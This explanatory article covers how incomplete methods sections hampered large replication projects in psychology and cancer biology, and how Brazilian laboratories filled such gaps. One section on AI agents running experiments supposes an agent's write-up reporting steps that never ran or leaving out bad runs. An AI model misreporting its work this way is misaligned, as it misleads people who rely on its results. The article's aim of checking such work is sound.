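# Underspecified methods in the large replication projects, and what they imply for experiments run by AI

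## What it takes to repeat an experiment from its description

Replication is the practice of testing a published finding again with newly collected data, to find out whether it holds outside the laboratory that first reported it. The second team usually had no part in the first experiment and works from a written description, so the quality of the test depends partly on the quality of the description. During the 2010s, researchers in psychology and cancer biology organised large projects to repeat dozens of published experiments, and they learned how many decisions a published methods section leaves to its reader. AI systems have since begun to run experiments and write them up, and anyone who wants to check that work faces the same difficulty.

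### Three checks on one result

Suppose a psychologist asks 47 students how long they slept last night, has them study a list of 30 words, and counts how many each recalls an hour later. She reports that the students who slept longer recalled more. A colleague who doubts this can test it by reproduction, a robustness check or replication.

Reproduction means repeating the same analysis on the same data. The colleague takes the file of 47 students, runs the calculation that the psychologist described and checks whether the result matches hers. It should match, and if it doesn't, one of the two has made an error. In *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) distinguish such a mismatch from what they call a process failure, in which nobody can repeat the analysis because the data, the code or the software is missing. A process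 failure leaves the result unverified, but it isn't evidence that the result is wrong.

A robustness check keeps the data and varies the analysis within reason. Perhaps the psychologist left out two students who had drunk coffee before the test. Another analyst might keep them, or adjust for age. If the link between sleep and recall disappears when the coffee drinkers are included, the claim depends on that one exclusion. Such decisions can matter a good deal. Nosek and colleagues cite a project in which 29 teams were given the same data and question, and their results varied substantially.

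Replication needs new data. The colleague recruits other students, gives them a word list and checks whether sleep is again associated with recall. The new study can't match the original in every respect, since the students, the room and the year all differ. Nosek and colleagues therefore treat calling a study a "replication" as a theoretical commitment to the belief that the remaining differences are irrelevant to the finding. That belief can be wrong, and sometimes it is hard to judge which differences matter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original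 claim, and a description of the procedure alone may not make that clear.

Barba (2018) found that some research groups use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, while others distinguish between them but disagree about which word means what. The definitions used by Nosek and colleagues go back to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The Center for Open Science adopted nearly the same definitions in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). It conceded that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" had collected new data, which makes them replication projects under these definitions, though they are still known by their old names.

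### The large projects

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology began in November 2011 as a collaboration open to anyone, and the non-profit Center for Open Science later supported it. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications by 270 contributing authors, who chose their studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. The teams worked from more than the printed papers. The project's procedure told them to ask the original authors for study materials and to send them the new protocol (the step-by-step instructions and analysis plan) for comment.

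In the Many Labs series, many laboratories test the same small set of findings. The first paper, Klein and colleagues' *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), covered 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. *Many Labs 2* (2018) covered 28 findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. For *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues repeated ten studies from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology whose original authors had objected to the replication designs before data collection began. They ran each study with the earlier protocol and with a revised one.

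The Center for Open Science ran the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology from 2013 to 2020 with Science Exchange, a company that arranges research services. The project originally aimed to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published from 2010 to 2012, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* by Errington, Denis and colleagues. The team could not design any of the repeats from the original paper alone, which was one of several obstacles.

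### Procedure, materials, data and analysis

A second team needs four kinds of information to repeat an experiment, and an ordinary cell-culture study shows how each can go missing. A laboratory wants to know whether a drug slows the growth of tumour cells. It reports that it treated the cells with the drug, stained them with an antibody that marks dividing cells, and after three days found significantly fewer dividing cells than in untreated dishes. This is clear to a reader, but anyone repeating the experiment soon runs into gaps, which are choices they must make that the published description does not settle.

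The procedure is what the experimenters did, in what order, for how long and in what amounts. It includes details such as how crowded the dishes were when they added the drug. Cells that have run out of room divide less anyway, so a drug added to a full dish may appear to do little. Such details are easily left out of a description because experimenters set them by habit. Errington and colleagues had comparatively few questions about one experiment, but even its description left out cell density, among other things.

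Materials are the things the experimenters used, such as the cells, the drug and the antibody here, or the questionnaires, pictures or word lists in a psychology experiment. Suppliers sell many antibodies against the same protein, and some bind better than others. With a catalogue number, the second team would know which one to order. Some materials are not sold, such as a strain of mouse that the original laboratory bred or a line of cells that it altered, so the second team has to ask for a sample.

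The data are the measurements, or at least a summary that gives the number of dishes, the average count, and how widely the counts varied. If the paper contains only a bar chart, or one photograph labelled "representative", the second team can still treat cells with the drug. But it cannot tell how large the original effect was, so it cannot work out how many dishes a fair test requires. When Errington and colleagues on the cancer biology team had no numbers, they estimated them from the height of the bars and the length of the error bars in the published graphs.

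Analysis covers every step between the measurements and the claim, including deciding how dark a stained cell must be to count as dividing, which dishes to throw out, and which statistical test to use before calling a result significant. In one mouse experiment, Errington and colleagues found no account of how the original team had determined the "positive area" of a stained tissue sample, so they had to guess. Even a prose description that looks complete may not be enough. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues note in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* that analysts can find it hard to translate such descriptions back into code.

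Anyone with the data and a full account of the analysis can attempt a reproduction, even without knowing how crowded the dishes were. A replication requires the procedure and materials, and researchers also use the original data to plan it.

Many gaps in a description are harmless, such as leaving out the colour of the bench. A description is underspecified when it has gaps that could change the result. It is sufficient, roughly, when any competent reading of it leads to a fair test of the claim. A reader often cannot tell a harmless gap from a serious one, and the original team may not know either.

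Descriptions of method can have gaps for reasons other than carelessness. Errington and colleagues name word limits, the limits of what authors can put into words, their sense of what is important, and rewards that favour exciting outcomes over full accounts of method. In *The Reproducibility Project*, a chapter written in 2012, the Open Science Collaboration worried that descriptions of method were becoming "more illustrative than substantive", especially in journals that favour short articles. Online supplements could have provided room for more detail. But when the group searched the 2011 articles of *Psychological Science*, one such journal, only 16.8 per cent contained the phrase "Supplemental Material", and even in those the extra material did not necessarily describe the method in full.

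### Effect size and statistical power

To compare an original study with its replication, researchers need a common measure of how strong a relation is, called an effect size. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology converted its results to the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The square of r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If the sleep study found r = 0.40, sleep and recall would share 16 per cent of their variation. At r = 0.20, they would share 4 per cent. Halving r removes three quarters of the shared variation, so the same drop can look modest or severe depending on whether a writer reports r or its square.

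Even if sleep had nothing to do with recall, a sample of 47 students would rarely give an r of exactly zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time (p < 0.05). Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size is real. By a standard calculation, a study of 47 students has a power of about 80 per cent if the true r is 0.40. If the true r is only 0.20, power falls to about 27 per cent, and the study would need 194 students to reach 80 per cent.

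A replication with too few participants can fail even though the finding is true and the method flawless, or as the Open Science Collaboration puts it, "for mathematical rather than empirical reasons". Both Reproducibility Projects planned for at least 80 per cent power to detect the effect that the original team had reported, but the actual power is lower if the true effect is smaller. Published effects tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results and a small study of a weak effect reaches significance mainly when chance has exaggerated it. A failed replication therefore has at least three possible explanations: the original claim was false, the method differed in some way that mattered, or the sample was too small for the true effect. Missing detail in the original paper makes the second more likely, and also the third when the paper lacks the figures needed to plan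 the sample.

### Plans fixed before the data

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, procedure and analysis plan, usually in a public registry, before collecting data. If the psychologist had preregistered a rule to exclude coffee drinkers, readers would have no reason to suspect that she dropped those two students because the result looked better without them.

A Registered Report adds review by other scientists. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines* for reviewers, they assess the proposal before data collection and later the full study with its results. Cambridge University Press says in *Registered Reports* that the format is meant to reduce publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only significant results. Once a journal has accepted the plan, it can't reject the study because of an unwelcome outcome. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology used this format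 for its replications, and Errington and colleagues report that reviewers in the second round were told to disregard whether an experiment had "succeeded".

The format also helps with missing detail, because a team that must submit its protocol for review has to write down choices it might otherwise have made at the bench. Reviewers can then object while there is still time to change them. But neither preregistration nor review can recover the original team's choices. If nobody remembers how crowded the dishes were in 2010, the density stated in a Registered Report may be wrong.

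### Why the question arises for AI

AI agents are language models that plan and act through tools, for instance by writing and running code. They now carry out experiments and write up the results, most easily when the whole experiment runs on a computer. Some of these experiments concern the safety of AI systems. For example, an agent might be asked to test whether a new training method makes a model less willing to help with dangerous requests. It writes several hundred test requests, sends them to the model before and after training, scores the answers and reports that harmful replies fell from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A developer could use that figure when deciding whether to release the model.

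When an AI agent runs an experiment, the write-up is also the output of a language model. It may describe a step that never ran or omit runs that went badly. Human authors can do the same, but the replication teams could write to them and ask. The same agent, if asked later, may give only a plausible guess unless someone kept the record of the session. Rerunning the experiment is one way to check the reported figure without relying on the agent's account.

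Being able to rerun an experiment is different from being able to judge it, whether a human or an AI ran it. Nosek and colleagues stress that a finding can pass checks of reproduction, robustness and replication and still be invalid, because the treatment did not do what its designers intended or the measure captured something else. Suppose that in the agent's experiment the scoring program counts every very short answer as a refusal, and the new training only makes the model's answers shorter. Anyone who reruns the code will again see the measured rate of harmful replies fall from 20 per cent to 5, but a reader who has the scoring rule and a sample of the answers can find the fault without running anything.

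Readers can also sometimes detect an unreliable result in an experiment they couldn't repeat. If the agent had not named the model's version or settings, nobody could repeat the test with confidence, but a reader with the scoring rule and the answers could still see that the 5 per cent figure should not be trusted.

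## What the cancer biology project could not find in the papers

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology had to turn published papers into protocols that other laboratories could follow, so it tested the papers' methods sections as well as their findings. Before the laboratory work began, Errington and colleagues recorded what each paper contained, what they had to ask the original authors for, and what they received.

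### How the team chose and coded the experiments

In 2013 the team searched several databases for basic cancer research published from 2010 to 2012 and selected the papers with the highest citation and readership figures from each year. It excluded papers that reported only genomics, proteomics or other high-throughput work. The first list had 50 papers. After hearing from the original authors, the team judged that it could not feasibly repeat two of them, and for a third it never received the mouse model it had requested. It added three replacements, bringing the total to 53, but then stopped replacing papers because such problems were proving common. Of the 53 papers, 35 had appeared in the Nature family of journals, 11 in the Cell family and four in the Science family.

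The team looked in each paper for experiments that supported the main conclusions and that it could afford to repeat. It found between one and 11 in each, and 193 in all.

Errington and colleagues coded every experiment on six points. They recorded whether they could get the data, whether the paper reported a statistical analysis, whether they could get the analysis code, and whether the original authors offered to share key materials. They also judged, on six-step scales, how much clarification the description needed and how helpful the original authors were in providing it.

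### Missing numbers

The papers rarely gave all the numbers the team needed to plan its sample sizes. For 53 of the 193 experiments (27 per cent), the paper had only representative images or graphs.

Errington and colleagues therefore asked the original authors for whatever was not public. Four experiments had at least some data in the paper or in open files. The authors sent raw data for another 31 and summary figures for 27. The team got nothing for the remaining 131 experiments (68 per cent). This means an outsider could have attempted a reproduction for at most 35 experiments.

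When a paper showed only a single representative image, the team measured it, treated that value as the average, and estimated how many animals or dishes it would need under a range of assumptions about how much the results varied. The estimates were only as reliable as those assumptions.

Descriptions of the analysis were also often missing or incomplete. The papers reported a statistical analysis for 78 experiments (40 per cent), and for 16 of those the team could not tell which test had been used. Analysis code was open for one of the 78. The original authors shared code for ten more and extra details of the analysis for four, which left 63 with nothing beyond the paper. That number is partly so high because the team did not always ask for code.

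### Gaps in the procedure

To grade how well the methods were described, the team read each paper and its supplementary files, drafted a protocol, and noted every point they would have to ask the original authors about. Errington and colleagues sorted the 193 experiments as follows.

| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few points | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
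| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

The zero in the top row is the project's best-known result. That row sets a strict standard, because one missing catalogue number was enough to exclude an experiment. Nearly half of the experiments (94) needed only few or some clarifications, and 39 needed strong or extreme ones.

The paper's examples show how widely the grades differ. The description of one experiment that needed few clarifications left out catalogue numbers, the density of the cells when the experimenters introduced foreign DNA into them or harvested them, and some settings for gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, such as the injection volume. This technique separates the molecules in a sample and identifies them by mass. A laboratory that uses it every week could use its own settings, but it couldn't know whether they matched the original ones.

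In an experiment graded moderate, the team could not tell how much DNA or virus the original laboratory had given the cells, or how it had prepared them for flow cytometry, in which a machine measures cells one at a time as they pass a laser. The team also could not tell which of the measured cells the laboratory had counted, and a different counting rule can change the result from the same dish.

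An experiment graded extreme involved injecting mice with tumour cells that glow in the presence of a chemical called luciferin, so that a camera can follow the tumour's growth. The published description did not say how many cells were injected, in what volume or by what method. It also left out the dose of luciferin, where it went into the animal and how long the experimenters waited before taking the picture. It was unclear which days the measurements were taken on and how the reported ratios were calculated. Two competent laboratories could fill these gaps quite differently and both claim to have followed the paper.

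#### The doxorubicin experiment, step by step

Errington and colleagues describe one protocol in more detail. The original team gave mice with prostate tumours the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, either alone or with a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) meant to help drugs penetrate the tumour.

The replicators first had to make the peptide. The paper gave the peptide's sequence and referred to a "standard" technique, but neither the paper nor the works it cited contained a detailed protocol.

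Next the team needed mice with tumours. They knew the strain and sex of the mice, the type of cell to implant and how many cells to use, but the paper had no detailed protocol for growing the tumours in the prostate or for removing them afterwards. For these steps, the team followed the usual practice of the laboratory that would do the replication.

The team could find or work out from the paper how most of the measurements were made. The exception was the stain for dying cells. The paper did not define the "positive area" mentioned earlier, so the team wrote its own rule into the protocol.

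The paper gave the sample size, variability and statistical tests for the analysis, but no raw data or code. The team graded the whole description as needing strong clarification.

The gaps in this paper were of different kinds. A peptide with the right sequence is probably much the same whoever makes it, and a chemist can check the product. But the rule for what counts as positive area directly affects the reported result, and there is nothing to check it against. Despite these gaps, the team registered three of the four experiments it had selected from this paper and completed all three.

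### What the original authors supplied

The team sent the original authors its draft protocols and a list of questions. It also asked them for key materials that it could not buy or order from a repository, such as altered cell lines, antibodies, mice and plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry a gene into a cell). It needed such materials for 136 of the 193 experiments, and the authors were willing to share them for 94 of those 136 (69 per cent).

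Help with the protocols varied more widely. Errington and colleagues rated the authors extremely helpful for 51 experiments, very helpful for 28, moderately helpful for 18, somewhat helpful for 18 and minimally helpful for 17. For the other 61 experiments, nearly a third, the authors were not at all helpful or did not reply. For six of the 53 papers, the authors never answered repeated messages. Others questioned the value of replications and declined to take part. Some answered but added little, for example replying that "a standard procedure was used" when asked for specific steps.

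Some of the original research groups were very helpful. One corresponding author tracked down former colleagues who had moved to other institutions. Another group had studied how a protein called caveolin-1 affects the tissue around a tumour, and its paper did not make clear which of several strains of knockout mice (mice bred to lack a gene) the experiment required. The group supplied the stock numbers, the tumour cells, the raw data and a detailed staining protocol. It also sent the criteria, approved by its ethics committee, for when to put an animal down. Most readers would see these criteria as an administrative matter, but they were part of the method because they had determined how many days the mice stayed in the study. The group also added an assay that it had left out of the paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

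The original authors were slightly less helpful when an experiment needed more clarification, but the amount needed explains little of the variation in their helpfulness. Errington and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between the two across experiments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.33 to −0.06. Across papers the correlation was −0.24, with an interval that just included zero. The pattern was much the same for work on cells, work on animals and the other kinds of technique.

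The ratings don't show whether authors were unwilling or unable to help. A student who had done the work might have left with the notebooks before the requests arrived. The effect is the same for anyone trying to repeat the experiment, but the remedy differs. Better archives would help with lost records but not with a refusal to share a mouse.

### From 193 experiments to 50

The number of experiments fell at every stage of the project.

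| Stage | Experiments left | Lost since the previous stage | What the project's authors blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | | |
| Kept after exchanges with the original authors | 110 | 83 | Refused or delayed materials, infeasible designs, rising cost and time |
| Submitted for peer review | 97 | 13 | No separate reason, but the same pressures applied |
| Accepted as Registered Reports | 87 | 10 | One report withdrawn because of the cost of revisions, two rejected |
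| Started in the laboratory | 76 | 11 | No separate reason, but cost and time across the project weighed on such decisions |
| Completed | 50 | 26 | Technical failures, cells and animals that behaved unexpectedly, cost and time |

The project lost the most experiments, 83, during the exchanges with the original authors. This loss is also the hardest to explain, because Errington and colleagues do not divide it by cause. They mention that some authors declined to share materials and that some legal agreements for transferring materials were likely to take very long. They also say that they gave up some viable experiments early so that they could finish others that were further along. The 83 therefore include experiments that the team could have repeated with more money.

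Materials could be seriously delayed even when everyone was willing to share them. For a study of a gene called PTENP1, the original authors agreed to send a plasmid, but after more than a year the institutions involved had still not finalized the agreement. The team rebuilt the plasmid itself, at extra cost, and deposited it in a public repository. The wait would have been shorter if the plasmid had already been in the repository, but not if the paper had only described its methods more fully.

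Once a Registered Report had been through review, the team had a full protocol, and most of the laboratories' later trouble came from experimental systems that behaved unexpectedly. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (2021) describes several cases. In one, cells that should have formed colonies in a soft gel grew on the floor of the dish beneath it, and nobody could interpret the result. In another, a first attempt to make cells produce the required proteins failed, and the team suspended the work for lack of resources. In such cases the team usually turned to other replications it was more likely to finish.

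Accounts of the project often reduce these problems to missing information, which was a real obstacle but does not explain the later losses. Offord's *Study Finds Reproducibility Issues in High-Impact Cancer Papers*, in The Scientist, says that for the studies left unrepeated, the team often could not get enough information about the methods and had to abandon the attempt. Chemistry World's *Replication failures cast doubt on some cancer studies* attributes the fall to 50 experiments to some authors' lack of transparency about data, reagents and protocols. It is right to include materials.

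Missing protocol detail was not the only thing that stopped the experiments. All 193 descriptions had gaps, including those of the 50 experiments that the team completed, so gaps alone cannot explain why some experiments were finished and others were not. Of the 143 unfinished experiments, 37 dropped out after reviewers had accepted a complete protocol, and another ten dropped out during review, after the team had written a protocol to submit. The team had therefore got past the design stage in 47 of the unfinished experiments, about a third.

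It is impossible to say how much of the rest was due to poor description. Even when the team eventually filled in missing details, doing so took time and money, and shortages of both then ended other experiments. Some gaps may also have gone unnoticed in accepted protocols and caused experiments to fail in the lab. Errington and colleagues say that their decisions to stop depended partly on problems with the particular experiment and partly on estimates for the whole project, so even a full list of reasons would not show exactly what share was due to each cause.

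An experiment that the team stopped is not a failed replication, because it never tested the original claim. The project's success rates cover only experiments that produced results.

### Time and cost

On average, a paper took 197 weeks, nearly four years, to go through the whole process. Errington and colleagues break this down into 30 weeks to design the replication and submit the Registered Report, 19 for its review, 12 to prepare, 90 in the laboratory, 24 to analyse and write up, and 22 for the final review. These averages cover different groups of papers, because fewer reached the later stages. Still, the design stage, when the team was trying to get details and materials, was much shorter than the laboratory work.

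The initial budget was $25,000 per paper. The estimate rose to $35,750 by the start of peer review of the Registered Reports and to $42,017 by the start of data collection. The final average was $52,574. The replications also used more animals than the originals, about 30 per experiment compared with 24, because the team wanted a good chance of detecting the reported effect.

The appendix to the paper by Errington and colleagues gives $52,574 as the average cost of a replication study, which usually covered several experiments from one paper. The paper's discussion instead describes about $53,000 as the cost of one experiment, and the figure is sometimes given that way elsewhere. The total of $1,524,640 is consistent with the appendix, since it equals 29 times the average and 29 papers reached the laboratory. Divided by the 50 completed experiments, the total comes to about $30,500 each,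 including spending on experiments the team later stopped. None of these figures includes the cost of the staff who ran the project, or the value of donated reagents and discounts from laboratories.

### Results of the completed experiments

The 50 completed experiments came from 23 papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 effects from these experiments, since one experiment might measure both tumour size and the survival of the mice. For the positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, the median effect size was 85 per cent smaller in the replications than in the originals. Of the replicated effects, 79 per cent were in the original direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance alone.

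There is no single test of whether a replication succeeded, so the team used seven methods. Five of them worked for both positive findings and findings of no effect. These included checking whether the new result matched the original in statistical significance (and, for positive findings, in direction), and whether the two estimates were compatible given their uncertainty. Of the 112 effects the team could judge by all five methods, 51 (46 per cent) passed at least three. The rate was 80 per cent for original findings of no effect and 40 per cent for positive findings, but there were only 15 findings of no effect.

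The team found no consistent link between replication success and whether the original authors shared materials, or between success and the quality of their clarifications. This is weak evidence that detail doesn't matter, because the comparison rests on 97 positive effects from 19 papers, and experiments with the least cooperative authors may have dropped out before they could be included. The clearest predictor of success was the size of the original effect, with larger effects more likely to replicate.

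### Objections to the count

Three features of the sample and the coding limit what the design-phase figures can show about science in general.

The papers were prominent, and nearly all came from three families of journals. Such journals often allow little space, which limited the supplementary figures in the caveolin paper, so methods in less prestigious journals may be fuller. They may also be worse, because those journals can have fewer resources for checking. We can't tell which from the project. The project also excluded papers that contained only genomics or proteomics, which probably lowered the figure for open data, since those fields have public databases for their data.

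The project's own team did the coding. Several members worked for the Center for Open Science, whose mission is to increase openness in research, and two were employed by Science Exchange and held shares in it. Errington and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ratings rest on their subjective experience, and they report no rate of agreement between independent coders. A different team might well have moved experiments between "some" and "moderate", but it would have had less room to disagree about whether raw data arrived or an author replied. The coding for each experiment is public, so others can recheck it.

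The papers appeared between 2010 and 2012, before many journals introduced reporting checklists, so the figures may not describe cancer biology today.

Some of the original authors also disputed the project's assessment of their findings, as Offord reported, and such disputes can be hard to settle. One replication tested whether cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, were especially sensitive to a class of drugs called PARP inhibitors. The team could not obtain all of the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. Errington and colleagues report that the reviewers raised no concern about this when they approved the protocol. After the replication failed to find a significant effect, reviewers pointed to the different cell lines as a likely reason and asked the team to call the result inconclusive, which it declined to do. The reviewers may have been right about the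 cells, but only a further experiment could show it. These disputes affect how much weight to put on the 46 per cent, but they have little bearing on whether the papers contained catalogue numbers or raw data.

### Reporting in newer papers

Evidence from later work in neighbouring fields is mixed. Data sharing appears to be more common. In the review *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, 69.6 per cent of the 204 studies that had generated their own data shared the raw data, and about 36 per cent shared code. The cancer project had found open data for 2 per cent of its experiments, but the two samples differ in subject as well as date, so the gap cannot all be attributed to progress. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* covered 255 articles on opioid addiction from 2019 to 2023 and found that transparency and replication practices were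 still uncommon, with no replications among the 255.

Reporting of safeguards against bias in animal experiments has improved in some respects at most. For the 15 animal experiments that the cancer project completed, Errington and colleagues found that one of the original experiments reported assigning animals to groups at random. None reported blinding, which means keeping experimenters unaware of which animals received the treatment. *Carrier-free self-assembled nanodrugs in cancer therapy*, a recent review, found random assignment in 18 of 29 studies with animal experiments, but blinding in none.

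Authors often write that they did something "as described previously" and cite an earlier paper instead of giving the steps. In *Shortcut citations in the methods section*, Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues (2024) examined more than 750 papers from March 2020 in leading neuroscience, biology and psychiatry journals, and found that over 90 per cent used such citations. These shortcuts do no harm if the cited source describes the method fully and the authors followed it. The researchers traced the shortcut citations in 15 of the papers. Some led to a usable description, but others led to a source that the reader could not identify or open, one with too little detail, or one that cited another paper for the method. The doxorubicin team had the same problem when it looked for the peptide protocol in the cited references. Fewer than a quarter of the journals that Standvoss and colleagues checked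 had a policy on how to report methods already described elsewhere.

*Meningioma animal models*, a review of animal studies of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, comes closest to the cancer project's question. The reviewers rated 59 per cent of the studies as fully describing the animal experiment, and 27 per cent as describing it too poorly for anyone to repeat. The difference between that 59 per cent and the cancer project's none out of 193 does not show how much reporting has improved, because the meningioma reviewers rated descriptions as readers, whereas the cancer biology team had to write each protocol for another laboratory to carry out. Some gaps become visible only when someone has to order the cells and decide how many to inject.

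## What happens when laboratories fill the gaps themselves

The cancer biology team could ask the original authors about whatever a paper left out, so its results don't show how much it could have done from the published text alone. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of laboratories, tested what happens when laboratories have only the text. Its coordinators gave the same incomplete account of an experiment to as many as three laboratories, which filled the gaps separately and then ran the experiment. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) reports the results.

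The coordinators wrote to the original authors but kept the answers out of the protocols and saved them for later analyses. They explained in eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the coordinating team, that they wanted to know how often laboratories could replicate a finding from the published article alone.

### From one methods section to three protocols

In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, Amaral, Neves and colleagues (2019) announced a plan to repeat between 60 and 100 experiments in three laboratories each. The team settled on 60, with 20 for each of three common methods. The MTT assay uses a dye that living cells turn purple to estimate how many cells are alive. RT-PCR estimates how active a gene is by copying its RNA into DNA and multiplying the DNA until there is enough to measure. The elevated plus maze is a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and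 two open ones. Researchers interpret more time spent on the open arms as a sign that a rat or mouse is less anxious.

The experiments came from a random sample of Brazilian life science articles published from 1998 to 2017, whereas the cancer project had picked prominent papers. From each article the team took the first comparison that showed a significant difference between two groups. It accepted only experiments that used commercially available materials and had an expected cost of no more than 5,000 reais (about $1,300 at the time) per replication. These rules avoided many of the obstacles that had held up the cancer project, such as mice that only one laboratory could supply.

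The coordinators worked from an exhaustive list of steps for each method, as Fanelli, Tan and colleagues describe in *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* (2025). They copied what the article said into a draft protocol and left the missing details blank. Each laboratory received the draft without the article or its results, and had to fill in the blanks while staying as close as possible to the published method. A laboratory could depart from that method if it lacked a reagent or equipment, or if the method could not properly measure the outcome. For example, some articles gave the wrong sequences for primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine which gene RT-PCR copies.

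Hiding the original results was important because a laboratory that knew about the large drop in living cells could have chosen, from several reasonable incubation times, the one most likely to reproduce it.

At least two reviewers then checked each protocol, usually a member of the coordinating team and someone from a laboratory that was not repeating the same experiment. They had access to the original article and sent their comments back as questions until the protocol was complete. Another coordinator made a last check before the team registered the protocol publicly. The three readings of an article were not fully independent, because the coordinators helped review all of them and may have made them more alike. Even so, the coordinators told eLife that they ended up with three non-identical protocols for each experiment.

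Laboratories also had to judge whether the details already in the draft were correct. In one step of the draft for an MTT experiment, a concentration was mistakenly given in micromolar instead of millimolar, which made it a thousand times weaker. Two of the three laboratories noticed and corrected the error, according to the reply to reviewers that eLife published with the paper. The third did not, and the team later declared that laboratory's replication invalid.

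### Deciding which replications counted

The laboratories recorded each step of their work in a detailed spreadsheet, from which the coordinators compiled a list of deviations from the registered protocol. Three members of a validation committee judged whether each replication was valid, using the protocol, the original article and the notes on what the laboratory had done, but not the results. They rated the deviations from 1 (no relevant differences) to 5 (too different to count as a direct replication). The committee discussed any replication that received a high rating or that anyone thought invalid. Members stayed out of discussions of their own work.

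Without this blinding, a committee could have blamed a failed replication on a flaw in the method, or overlooked the same flaw in a successful one. In the cancer project, the dispute over the Ewing's sarcoma cells began only after the replication failed.

The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications (79 per cent), covering 56 experiments, without any help from the original authors. The others fell through because materials were inaccessible, or because laboratories left the project or missed its deadline. The cancer project completed 26 per cent of its experiments with the original authors' help, but *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* attributes the difference largely to the Brazilian project's choice of simpler experiments. The Brazilian replications do show that a competent laboratory can usually fill a gap in the methods and proceed. It is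 harder to tell whether the resulting experiment still tests the original claim.

The committee accepted 90 of the 143 replications, covering 45 experiments. It rejected 18 for protocol deviations and 12 for using an inadequate experimental unit, which is whatever counts as one independent observation, such as one animal or one separately grown batch of cells. It rejected another nine for samples that were too small, six for insufficient documentation, two for results that nobody could interpret and six for a combination of reasons. The laboratories agreed with 77 per cent of the rejections.

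### Replication rates

The team used five criteria for success. For three of them, it combined the replications of an experiment by meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of their results.

| Criterion | First preprint | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimate lies within the 95% prediction interval of the replications | 45% | 44% (17 of 39) |
| The combined replication estimate lies within the original 95% confidence interval | 26% | 29% (13 of 45) |
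| The combined estimate is significant and in the original direction | 19% | 20% (9 of 45) |
| At least half of the replications are significant and in the original direction | 15% | 22% (10 of 45) |
| At least half of the laboratories judged the replication successful | 40% | 42% (19 of 45) |

The latest version is the reviewed preprint that eLife published in July 2026, and all figures here come from it unless stated otherwise. The eLife interview uses figures from the first preprint, which reported 97 valid replications of 47 experiments. After posting the first preprint, the coordinators met the laboratories online to discuss the results and found mistakes in how they had compiled the data. They checked every data sheet again and revised the data for 26 replications and the validation decision for seven. They had earlier sent each laboratory a summary of its results and asked about discrepancies,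 but that check missed these errors. The coordinators told the eLife reviewers that some laboratories had probably treated it as a formality, since some of the errors were as obvious as reversed group labels.

The corrections hardly changed the overall results. Only 12 of the 45 experiments met at least half of the criteria that applied to them. The median difference between the treated and untreated groups was 80 per cent in the original articles and 8 per cent in the replications, counting effects in the opposite direction as negative. The success rates were much the same when the team included the replications that the committee had rejected.

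The measurements also varied more within the replications than the original articles had reported, especially in the RT-PCR experiments, so some replications had less statistical power than planned. Among the 35 experiments with adequate combined power, 26 per cent had a significant result in the original direction, compared with 20 per cent overall. The sample is also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate of 9 in 45 runs from about 11 to 34 per cent.

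In the cancer project, 39 per cent of positive findings were significant in the original direction when replicated. The original authors' help may have contributed to this higher rate, but we can't tell how much from comparing the two projects, because they also differed in how they chose articles and experiments, in the field, and in who did the work. The cancer project often used commercial laboratories, while the Brazilian network was academic.

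### Heterogeneity and the prediction interval

Three laboratories that repeat an experiment will usually get different results by chance alone, because each measures a limited number of cells or animals. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond what this chance explains. Its usual measure is τ² (tau squared), the variance across laboratories of the true effect, which is what each would find with an unlimited sample.

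A prediction interval uses τ² to estimate where the true effect would lie in another, similar laboratory:

m ± t × √(τ² + s²)

Here m is the average effect, s is its standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty), and t is a multiplier that is about 2 when data are plentiful.

Suppose three laboratories test a drug and find that it reduces the number of living cells by 5, 20 and 35 per cent, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The average is 20 and the variance of the three results is 225. Sampling alone would produce a variance of about 25 (5 squared), which leaves 200 for τ². The squared standard error of the average is 225 ÷ 3 = 75. With a multiplier of 2, the prediction interval is 20 ± 2 × √275, or roughly −13 to 53. If the original article reported a reduction of 50 per cent, the experiment passes the first criterion in the table.

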